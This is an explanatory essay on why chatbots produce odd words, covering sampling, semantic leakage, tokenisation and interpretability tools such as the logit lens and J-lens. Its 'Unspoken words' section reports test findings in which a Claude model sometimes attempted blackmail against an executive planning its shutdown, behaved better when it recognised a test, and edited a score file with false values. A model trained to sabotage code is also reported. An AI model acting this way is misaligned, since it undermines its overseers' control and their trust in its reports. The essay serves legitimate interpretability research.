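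Repetition alone can't distinguish a fault in the model from an effect of the prompt. When the blogger put "There is $1,622 in my bank account" before the question about the mountain, the probability of "622" rose to 67.9%. ChatGPT gave the wrong height and remarked that it matched the bank balance perfectly. Anyone who only repeated this prompt would see the old height in about two-thirds of runs and might conclude that the model normally gives that answer. Deleting the irrelevant sentence about the bank account brings the rate back below 1%.

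It is best to change one thing at a time, first removing the suspicious word, then rewording the question, then trying another model. An oddity that survives rewording probably comes from the model. If it disappears when one word is removed, the prompt is involved. Neither result identifies the internal process. The blog post says that the model believes both heights at once, but the probabilities would look the same if the model had only learned how often each figure follows such a sentence. Choosing between such explanations requires other evidence, like measurements of the model's activations.

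### Human phrasing and trained habits

When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors", "our bodies" and "our biology". Marks and colleagues think the network still draws on the many human characters in its training text when it writes the assistant's replies.

The phrasing is also very common. *Why Do LLMs Think They Are Human?*, an unsigned post on a personal website, describes 2,200 replies from 11 models. The writer asked each model about ten topics, such as dreaming and jealousy, in four wordings, five times each, and checked by hand whether it had counted itself among humans. Models did so in 85.1% of replies when the question used "we", as in "Why do we dream?" The figure was 73.8% when the question mentioned "humans", 60.0% for "people" and 50.2% when it mentioned nobody ("What is the purpose of dreaming?"). The average over the four wordings was about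 67%.

One person labelled the cases behind these figures, and some were ambiguous. "We don't know why", for instance, may mean only that nobody knows. But the differences between topics support the training-text explanation. The rate for war was only 19.1%, and the writer points out that people seldom write about wars in general as things "we" did.

The counts are a poor measure of whether the models believe they are human. A person's choice between "we" and "they" also shifts with the wording of a question, without any change in what the person believes. The counts are a better measure of how the developer's work affects the models' wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included itself among humans in 153 of 200 replies, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, did so in 79. Something in the making of the newer model reduced the habit, although the counts can't show whether Anthropic intended this.

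Invented personal experience probably has the same origin. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) includes Meta AI's mention of an air conditioner "that I never ended up using", which would be ordinary in an advertisement for second-hand goods. In a sample conversation from Ibrahim and colleagues, a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the chatbot copes, and it says that it steps outside for a few minutes and recommends doing the same. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Chatbots have no bodies or belongings, so no one needs to investigate whether these claims are true. Their origin shows in how well each detail fits what a person would write in that situation.

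Such wording can still be a fault. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of 26 models, counts human pronouns and fabricated personal information as violations unless the user has asked for something like role-play. A misplaced "I" can also have a less obvious cause. In 0.4% of the test's checks, the model continued the user's message instead of answering it, so an "I" in the reply would refer to the user.

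Other phrases are habits the assistant learned in training. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, all four models validated the user's feelings or views in more than half of their messages, so "I understand how you feel" is weak evidence of anything specific to one conversation. The simplest test is to check whether the phrase also appears in response to unrelated prompts.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a secret word, told it not to reveal or hint at the word, and asked for a short joke. For 11 of 15 secret words, it wrote that scientists don't trust atoms "because they make up everything". A user whose secret word was "invoice" might have suspected that the joke alluded to made-up figures, until they saw the same joke for other words.

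When the secret was one of the other four words, the model told a joke about a library, as it did every time it had no secret. So the atom joke still suggested that the prompt contained a secret, but gave no clue to which one.

### Tokens in place of letters and digits

A model processes text in tokens, so one error can change several characters at once. The numbers 1,611 and 1,622 differ in two digits, but "611" and "622" were each a single token for GPT-4o, so sampling one token changed both digits. Two wrong digits therefore need not mean two separate failures or a deliberate change. The error came from conflicting websites, and tokenization determined only how much of the number changed at once.

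In the more familiar case of spelling questions, older chatbots often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which reaches the model as one or a few tokens with no separate letters. If the count improves when the user types the word with hyphens between the letters, tokenisation is a likely cause. This kind of error does reveal something about processing, namely the units in which the model receives text, but it doesn't show that the model can't count or that it was careless.

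### Words that leak from the prompt

The bank balance is a numerical example of a wider effect. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call it semantic leakage, where an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the answer. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". When a prompt said that a woman got cold feet before speaking and hurt herself a day later, the model gave her ankle as the injured part. The idiom has nothing to do with feet, but its literal meaning affected the answer.

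To measure this, the researchers wrote 109 prompts containing an irrelevant concept and paired each with a control prompt, such as "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "His favorite food is". They ran 13 models from the GPT and Llama families at four temperatures, ten times per prompt where possible. Software compared the meaning of each answer with the concept, here "koalas". A pair scored 1 if the test answer was closer to the concept than the control answer, 0 if it was further away, and 0.5 for a tie. The average of these scores is the Leak-Rate, which should be 50% if the concept has no effect.

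Every model scored above 50%, with rates from 61.2% to 85.5% depending on the model and on which of three measures of similarity the researchers used. GPT-4o scored 70.4%, 76.9% and 85.0% on the three measures. If unaffected pairs split evenly and affected pairs always score 1, a rate of 76.9% means that the concept influenced about 54% of the answers, not 76.9%.

People who did not know the purpose of the study also judged a sample of the answers. They put the Leak-Rate for the largest Llama 3 model at 66.7%, somewhat below the automatic rates of 71.2% to 77.3% but well above 50%. The researchers chose concepts with strong associations, so leakage is presumably rarer in everyday use.

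The Llama models leaked most at temperature zero, so the association must be in the scores and can't come from an unlucky draw. Temperature made no clear difference for the GPT models, but OpenAI's service gave varying answers even at zero, so someone checking an odd reply can't count on an exact repeat at that setting.

Leakage may not be an error. A person who reads "He likes koalas" just before a question about food may assume that the two sentences are connected. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) raises the possibility that leakage helps keep a text coherent. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested a related explanation, that the model is building a profile of the person described. They attached the concept to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". In tests with 246 such concepts, all nine models still leaked, and four leaked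 more than when both sentences were about the same person.

That is good evidence against the profile explanation. It doesn't rule out the broader coherence explanation, because a writer who mentions Henry's koalas just before Michael's dinner presumably has a reason.

The same study shows that leakage can carry stereotypes. The prompts described someone walking past a place such as a flower shop and asked for the person's likely gender. Concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, even though these concepts had nothing to do with the person. An unexplained "she" in a reply may therefore come from a shop in the background. In that case, it reveals an association the model learned in training rather than an opinion about the person.

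Holtzman and West found that models can leak a secret even when instructed not to. In their main test, a model wrote a short story after being given a secret word and told not to hint at it. A second copy of the model then had to choose which of two stories went with a given word. None of the stories contained the secret word, but the second copy chose correctly in 78.1% of comparisons for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79.3% for Llama 4, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the secret word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

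When models were given a stricter instruction, to avoid anything associated with the word, their stories often leaned toward its opposite. Opus 4.6, told to hide "patience", wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and drives off at over ninety. A reader who saw only the story might think the chatbot was angry.

The claim that all seven tested models leak seems too strong. GPT-5.4 scored 41.9% under the ordinary instruction, which Holtzman and West interpret as a reversed signal. But when two other models read its stories, they scored 43.3% and 50.0%, so any signal was weak. The 420 comparisons per model also use only 15 secret words, paired in every possible way, so each story appears in dozens of comparisons. Significance tests that treat these comparisons as independent will overstate the evidence. The results for Opus and Llama are large enough to remain convincing despite this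 problem, and the researchers obtained similar ones with other sets of words.

What happens inside the model is less clear. In *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, Terra Blevins, a researcher on the original study, suggested to Beeker that training on next-word prediction leaves concepts entangled. This is plausible, but these experiments don't test it directly, because they compare prompts with outputs.

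### Other software in the product

Besides running a network and a sampler, a chatbot product may add a system prompt, search the web, retrieve notes from old chats, filter the reply or pass the request to a different model. Any of these steps can produce wording that looks like a trait of the model. A step can also fail to run, as when ChatGPT told Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading essays it had never retrieved.

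*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four models strongly favoured themselves over competitors, but that the preference vanished when researchers queried them through the API, the interface by which programs send text to a model directly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, the preference returned when the researchers told the model which model it was. When they told it that it was a different model, it favoured that one instead. The preference therefore depended on text that the website supplied and the API did not. An observer who had tested only the website might have attributed the preference to something like self-love built into the network.

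If a slip appears in a chat app but not when the same model is used through the API, that suggests something in the app caused it. Someone without API access can at least switch off memory and web search and try again in a new account.

| Cause | Example | Telltale sign | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | "85" at a probability of 11% | Rare in repeated runs, and rarer at low temperature | How the sampler is set |
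| Human phrasing | "Our ancestors", or an air conditioner never used | People write the same way on that topic | The training text, and how far later training changed the phrasing |
| Trained verbal habit | The joke about atoms | The same words appear with unrelated prompts | What training has made likely |
| Tokenisation | Miscounted letters | The answer changes when the user splits the word up | The units in which the model receives text |
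| Semantic leakage | Yellow and the school bus | The effect goes when the irrelevant word goes, and may persist at temperature zero | Associations the model has learned |
| Other software | Self-preference that depends on the route | The website and the API give different results | Hidden instructions or retrieved text |

Several causes can also affect a single word. In the mountain example, conflicting websites gave the model two heights, the bank balance made the older one more likely, and the sampler happened to pick it. About a third of replies to the same prompt would have given the right height, but nobody would have taken a screenshot of those.

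## Comparing the word with what the model represented before it

Running a prompt again shows how often a model writes an odd word, but not what the model had computed when it wrote the word. To find that out, researchers need the model's activations, which they can record only if they have its weights. Developers have the weights of their own models, and anyone can download those of an open model such as Meta's Llama. A user with a screenshot from ChatGPT or Claude has to rely on experiments that other people ran, often on a different model.

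### Three tests

Suppose a chatbot is told not to mention a surprise party, and it writes "party" where the reader expected "meeting". The reader suspects that the forbidden topic was active inside the model and caused the word. Three tests would support that suspicion.

The first question is whether the activations represented the party before the word appeared. "Before" can mean at an earlier word, or in an earlier layer while the model was processing the same word. The last few layers are poor evidence because they represent whatever token the model is about to produce, regardless of why it produces it. Content in the middle layers, or several words earlier, is better evidence.

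The second test is whether changing the content changes the word, because a representation can be present without having any effect. The third is whether changing unrelated content by a similar amount leaves the word unchanged. Any large enough disturbance to the activations will change the output, so without this comparison, a changed word is weak evidence that the content influenced it.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. They found a pattern for "soccer" in the activations just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with an equally strong one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This result also partly meets the third test, because random damage would be very unlikely to make the model name the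 sport they had inserted.

Another experiment shows why the second test is necessary. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary of the research, describes giving Claude a passage in Spanish and replacing the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked to name the language, Claude said French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish, so the "Spanish" pattern, although present before the replacement, was not what kept the output in Spanish.

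### The seahorse emoji

The seahorse emoji is the best-known apparent slip for which someone has examined the model's internal processing. *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a website that tests models on whether the emoji exists, traces the question's popularity to a post on X on 6 September 2025. The emoji has never been part of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code. But heise online's statement that it never existed needs correcting, because Get Info's *Long time no sea* reported in July 2026 that a pre-Unicode seahorse had turned up. A chatbot still cannot print a seahorse emoji, because it can print only characters that have a code.

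To see what a model represents partway through its computation, researchers often use the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, a post about OpenAI's GPT-2. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step early. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the fixed matrix that turns activations into token scores, the result is

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

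where "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally does before this step. The highest scores show which tokens the model would produce if the computation stopped at that layer. This works reasonably well in late layers. In early ones the model may store information in a different form, and the resulting words often make no sense.

In her post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), Theia Vogel applied the logit lens to Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open models. At the point where the emoji was due, she found "sea", "horse" and the beginning of an emoji in the middle layers. In her account, the model had combined them into a representation of a seahorse emoji, much as it would for a fish or a horse. The final step normally converts such a representation into the matching token, but there is no token for a seahorse emoji, so the model produces something close.

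*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a similar explanation by Brian Huang, who describes the final step as a comparison between the activation and the pattern for each available token. To see how this goes wrong, suppose the activation has three parts, with strengths of 1 for "sea", 1 for "horse" and 2 for "emoji". Each token has a 1 or a 0 for each part, and its score is the sum of the strengths of the parts where it has a 1.

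| Token | Sea | Horse | Emoji | Score | Probability at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 42% |
| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 42% |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 16% |

A seahorse emoji would have scored 4 and had a 53% probability. Without it, the horse and the fish tie, and the sampler picks one at random. Which animal appears in a particular screenshot may therefore be due to chance, even if the failure to print a seahorse is not.

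Many emoji consist of several tokens. Dozens of animals may share the same first token, so that token can be correct. The model goes wrong at a later token, when it has to pick a specific animal and none of the options is a seahorse.

The model then continues from its own wrong output. The text now has a horse emoji where a seahorse emoji should be, and in human writing a retraction would often come next. The model can then try again, but its vocabulary still has no seahorse emoji.

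Only some of this account rests on measurement. Vogel's logit-lens readings support the claim that Llama represented "sea", "horse" and "emoji" together, but the user's question also contains those words, so some of what she found could come from the question. The final comparison with the available tokens and the model's reading of its own output need no experiment, because both are part of how the model's code works. Her readings can't establish that the seahorse pattern caused the particular emoji that appeared, or that the mismatch caused the retraction.

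Both claims can be tested on an open model. A researcher could replace the "horse" part of the pattern with "turtle", which has an emoji, and see whether Llama prints the turtle emoji and stops. Replacing an unrelated part of the activation should leave it failing as before. To test the claim about retraction, the researcher could insert different emoji into the reply and count how often the model retracts each one.

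None of this directly shows what happened inside GPT-5, whose replies made the question famous. OpenAI has not released GPT-5's weights, so outsiders can't apply the logit lens to it. The same explanation is plausible for GPT-5, because it also has to choose from a fixed set of tokens and its replies went wrong in a similar way, but two models can make similar errors for different reasons.

If Vogel is right about Llama, the horse emoji is a slip by the standard of represented concepts, because the model represented exactly what the user had asked for and the output failed to express it. But the slip revealed nothing hidden, which makes it nearly the opposite of the slips that interested Freud.

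### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to look for content that a model represents but is not about to say. The lens is based on which words would become more likely, immediately or later in the text, if an activation changed slightly.

Suppose that raising one number in a middle layer by 0.1 raises a certain number in the final layer by 0.02. The ratio is 0.2. A table of such ratios for every pair of numbers is called a Jacobian matrix. The researchers computed these matrices over a thousand prompts of the kind found in training text, for the current position and all later ones, and took the average for each layer:

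$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position where the change is made and $t'$ is a position where its effect appears. To read an activation, they multiply it by this average matrix and then apply the model's usual final step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

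The softmax, here at temperature 1, turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged.

The average matters because a pattern can have odd effects in a single conversation. If a user says "answer 'blue' whenever the animal is a spider", a pattern for spiders will make "blue" more likely in that conversation. That effect disappears when averaged across a thousand unrelated prompts, while the pattern's tendency to make the model say "spider" should remain.

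*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an older method that also fits a separate conversion for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that this method tends to skip ahead to the answer when a model works through unspoken steps. That makes it a poor tool for studying slips, where the relevant content is whatever differs from the output.

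When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five under an instruction to introspect, the J-lens listed "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the reply. The lists were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and they switched to the next token of the output in the last few layers.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own pattern in the J-lens, called a J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding together a small number of these vectors, none with a negative weight. The researchers usually allowed up to 25, because about that many seemed to be active at once. Any real activation is the sum of a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

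This part is small but has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers repeated the soccer experiment across 14 categories, always inserting an item that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. With pure J-lens vectors, the inserted item reached the top five in 88% of trials. The researchers also recorded a more general representation of each concept while the model prepared to answer "Tell me about" that concept, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part put the item in the top five in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in only 5%, although the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size.

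That comparison is a good check on whether any large change would have had the same effect. It also matters for the first test, because the remainder held about 93% of the variation in a typical concept's representation yet had very little effect on the model's answer. A researcher could therefore find "party" in the activations with some other method and still be looking at a part that hardly influences whether the model mentions a party.

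### What the lens can miss or invent

The basic J-lens lists only single tokens, so a name or phrase made of several tokens may appear in pieces or not at all. This could affect a well-known apparent slip involving "seahorse" in any model that splits the word into "sea" and "horse". The researchers also describe extensions of the lens for longer expressions.

Because of the averaging, the lens will tend to miss a pattern that makes the model say a word only in one unusual conversation, and an odd word in a screenshot could have such a cause. The method also treats the effect of an activation as proportional to its size, which is only approximately true.

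A ranked list always has a word at the top, even when the activation has no clear meaning, so the top word can be misleading. *J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the J-lens did best by one measure in seven of 11 layers, but that it put only nine different words at the top across all the prompts, all generic filler. The post traces these words to a few abnormally large numbers in GPT-2's activations, and warns that a lens can score well by predicting common tokens such as commas.

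GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so this failure doesn't refute the results from Claude Sonnet 4.5, where inserting a chosen word changed the answer to that word. The failure is still a reason to distrust a J-lens list without such an intervention, especially from an unfamiliar model. Most of the favourable evidence so far comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models. Anthropic has released code and, with the website Neuronpedia, a demonstration on open models, so other researchers can check the method on those models.

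### Unspoken words

Some of the words the J-lens lists would be startling in a reply. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model read the emails about the affair, the lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail". For the shutdown notice, it listed "threat" and "survival". Gurnee and colleagues also report that "panic" appeared in such tests without being explicit in the output.

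"Panic" is the hardest of these words to interpret. The lens shows only that an activation tends to make the model say "panic". The researchers describe this as an emotional reaction of the model, but a model processing a story about someone facing removal could represent panic regardless of who is supposed to feel it. Anthropic found that switching off the J-space made Claude's descriptions of experience flatter and more mechanical, whether it was describing itself or another person in an imagined scene. The same kind of representation apparently serves for both, so the word alone doesn't show whether the panic is the model's or someone else's.

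The same scenario provides stronger evidence about different words. Early in the prompt, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as staged. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the ordinary version of the test, but it sometimes did when the researchers switched off the patterns for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words. This passes the second test for behaviour, if not for a particular word, and Anthropic concludes that the model's good conduct may have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. The third test also matters here, because removing several patterns at once might have made the model behave worse for some unrelated reason.

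In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Another model, trained to write subtly sabotaged code, had "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" in its J-space at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests. An unmodified model had nothing similar, which makes it less likely that the requests themselves prompted those words.

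Other J-space contents look like comments on the model's own output. When Claude plays a character other than itself, "fictional" and "disclaimer" appear at the start of each turn. When researchers prefill a reply with something that goes against the model's preferences, "BUT" appears.

That "BUT" may reflect the likely wording of the rest of the reply rather than a suppressed objection. If a reply begins with a statement that the assistant would normally reject, "but" is very likely to appear later. The J-lens identifies words that the model may say later, so it would list "but" whether the model was registering an objection or was only likely to produce a sentence containing one. The two may not even be different things in a language model. To find out whether the pattern that the J-lens reads as "but" affects the reply, researchers could remove it and count how often the reply still changes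 direction.

These self-monitoring traces seem to come from post-training. Anthropic compared a model before and after this stage on a message from a user who mentions taking a dangerous dose of medicine, apparently unaware of the danger. "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared while the post-trained model was still reading the message, but only when the earlier model began to write a reply. The traces belong at least partly to the assistant persona and are not the remains of an earlier character that the training covered up.

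### Thinking about aquariums

In the experiments that come closest to studying suppressed thoughts, researchers ask a model to write one thing while thinking, or not thinking, about another. Jack Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025. He told Claude models to think about aquariums while writing out an unrelated sentence. In the other version, he told them not to think about aquariums.

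Lindsey compared the models' activations during the sentence with a pattern for aquariums that he had obtained separately. The models wrote the sentence both when he told them to think about aquariums and when he told them not to. The aquarium pattern was stronger than the baseline in both cases, and stronger when he told them to think about aquariums.

He also found that in newer models, the aquarium pattern had faded to its baseline level by the final layer, so the concept was present in the middle of the computation but had no apparent influence on the next word. In some older models, the pattern was still above baseline at the end, so an unintended mention of aquariums would be more likely there. But a raised pattern in the final layer is far from enough to make the model write "aquarium", because thousands of other tokens also receive some score.

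Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the J-lens. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" ranked first in the lens's output across a range of layers. When they told it to work out $3^2 - 2$ instead, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied sentence.

They repeated this over many trials under three conditions. With no instruction about the concept, it almost never appeared in the lens. When they told the model to think about the concept, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. When they told the model to ignore the concept, it appeared less often than when they told the model to think about it, but more often than with no instruction. The concept appeared more often when the wording was "don't think about" than when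 it was "ignore".

The researchers compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people who try not to think of a white bear think of one more often than if nobody had mentioned it. The results may have a simpler explanation. In further tests, mentioning the concept could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The pattern can therefore appear because the model processed the word "aquarium" in the prompt, without trying and failing to suppress it.

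"Damn" is harder to explain this way, since nobody put that word in the prompt. According to Anthropic, "damn" and "failure" frequently appear in the J-space alongside a concept that the model was told not to think about. The summary gives no rate, and it treats the words as a sign that Claude recognises its own lapse. Something in the network does seem to respond to the combination of a prohibition and the prohibited concept. But a person who describes failing not to think of a white bear might well say "damn", and a model trained on human writing could have learned that association without any further check on itself. One useful test would be to remove the forbidden concept from the activations. If "damn" disappeared too, the word was at least a response to the concept's presence; otherwise, the instruction alone had probably produced it.

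### From unspoken content to an unintended word

These experiments support part of the popular idea of a slip. A model can represent something that its text doesn't mention, and that content can affect what it does. So it is reasonable in general to suspect that more went on inside a chatbot than its reply contained.

It is a larger step to claim that a particular odd word revealed some of that content. In the copying experiments, the fruit, the sums and the aquariums stayed out of the sentence. In the soccer experiment, the content did reach the text, but the model had been asked to report it. The words "Panic", "BUT" and "damn" appeared on a researcher's screen, not in the model's output.

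*Latent Introspection* describes a model whose output contradicted its internal state. The researchers inserted a concept into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model denied that anyone had done so. The logit lens nevertheless showed clear signs of detection in the model's activations, though these signs weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works in such models, the rate of reported insertions rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

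The same internal signal could therefore stay out of the output under one prompt and reach it under another. This is about as close as these experiments come to showing content being held back and then released. But the researchers had inserted the concept themselves and asked about it directly, and it appeared in a correct answer rather than a slip.

The slender stringed instrument in Holtzman and West's "violin" story was, by any reasonable standard, an unintended hint at the secret word. But they compared only prompts and stories. They didn't record whether "violin" was active in the model just before it wrote "stringed", or test what it would have written without "violin".

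A researcher could combine the two methods by giving an open model a secret word, asking it ordinary questions, and looking for replies in which a related word appears where it doesn't belong. If the secret caused that word, the activations just before it should contain the secret. For example, if the secret is "violin" and the model writes "strings" where it doesn't fit, replacing "violin" with "trumpet" in those activations should make the model write "brass" instead, and replacing an unrelated concept should leave "strings" unchanged. The researcher would also have to count how often the secret was active and nothing odd appeared. If "violin" is in the J-space during most of the reply, finding it there just before a strange word is only weak evidence that it caused the word.

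Even a successful experiment would have found only a secret that the researcher had planted. When a model writes "we humans" in someone's screenshot, there is no planted belief to look for, and a search through lists of dozens of words at every layer and position will nearly always turn up something suggestive. A sensible researcher would therefore decide before looking which content would count, and check whether it also appears beside words that nobody found odd, precautions that Freud neglected with his young man on holiday.

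## Whether a model calculates mid-sentence, and whether that is deliberation

People who say that a chatbot "was calculating mid-sentence" may mean that it did some computation before producing the next word. They may instead mean that it had worked something out in advance, such as an intermediate result or a word due later in the sentence, or that it deliberated, weighing one option against another before choosing what to write.

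A language model computes every word it produces, and it does about as much arithmetic for "the" as for "95". An odd passage is therefore no better evidence of computation than an ordinary one. The claims that the model does work in advance or deliberates could be false, and testing them usually requires examining the model's internals.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, arrives at particular words. The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku using 30 million "features". Each feature is rarely active, and many match a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed how the features affected one another and the output. Because the graph describes the imitation,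 it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. They tested such hypotheses by changing activations in Haiku itself and observing what it wrote.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths favour 95.

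The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. If the model took the nearest such number, any estimate between 90 and 100 would give 95. This is a simplification, since the features raise and lower the scores of many tokens, but it explains how an estimate of 92 can lead to an exact answer.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced this longer conversation too and found the same features active, so Haiku had not switched to the method it described. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately.

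The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that doesn't ask for a sum. One prompt was a list of references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the volume's year, 1995, which Haiku predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The new last digit is what we would expect if Haiku was using the feature to add, since 9 and 9 make 18.

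So a model can do arithmetic in the middle of a sentence that contains no visible arithmetic. Another example suggests how this could cause a slip. Given "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly wrote 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards writing "9", while features that responded to the unfinished expression helped to pass the 9 on for multiplication. If the second group had too little effect, Haiku might write "9", a correct intermediate result, instead of the final answer.

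### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, as a model that produces one token at a time could do.

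Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording in the middle of the line to suit "habit". The researchers also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the likely last word only when they did it at the line break. If the "green" feature simply forced the model to say "green", the position should have mattered much less.

They then planted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the planted word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the first line was about boxes of books and ended in "delight", and Haiku had originally ended the next line with "might". With "green" planted, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. One of the successes they print ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit", so the 70% may be slightly too high.

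That figure measures how reliably Haiku writes towards a word that someone else has planted, not how often it plans a word itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether Haiku failed to plan in the others or their method missed the plan. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. The study establishes that Haiku sometimes plans ahead, but not that it did so in any given sentence.

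*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds an example from a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses the J-lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make a model say. After the first line, "The soldier marched into the night", the lens listed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended with "the morning light", so the replacement also changed the word before the rhyme. Anthropic ran both studies, but with different models and methods.

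### Unspoken steps, and a failed replication

The J-lens study also tested intermediate results outside poetry. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider and then recall that it has eight legs. The lens listed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the replacement made the answer that matched the new word the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

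Gurnee and colleagues tested whether their "spider" swap had worked only because the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8". They swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps like the "spider" one took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If they had worked only by changing the answer's pattern, both kinds should have taken effect at the same depth.

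In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes how he and two junior researchers tried to repeat the main experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Several of the general findings held, some weakly, but the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the sceptic's objection may be right about Qwen. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and paired facts that a model represents in similar ways, such as France and Paris.

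He thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic may have been due to a mistake of his own or to a weaker model, and he still finds Anthropic's evidence on both convincing. That seems a fair judgment about Claude. But most apparent slips come from models that nobody has tested in this way, and Qwen's results are a reason not to assume that every model plans rhymes or works through sums as Claude does. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, reports one small success with another model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" topped the J-lens list in layers 22 to 24 of 34, before words for body parts appeared. The article reports no attempt to change Gemma's answer by replacing the word.

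### What deliberation requires

Deliberation requires at least two options, considerations for or against them, and a comparison that affects which option the system takes. A pocket calculator produces intermediate results without making any such comparison.

Applied loosely, this definition would cover every token. The vocabulary supplies the options, the earlier text raises some scores and lowers others, and the scores affect which token the sampler draws. Even a choice between "big" and "large" would count as deliberation, and the term would mean the same as computation. A more useful test is whether the model represents a consideration separately from the options. If it does, researchers should be able to change the consideration without changing the options, and the choice should shift toward the option that the new consideration supports.

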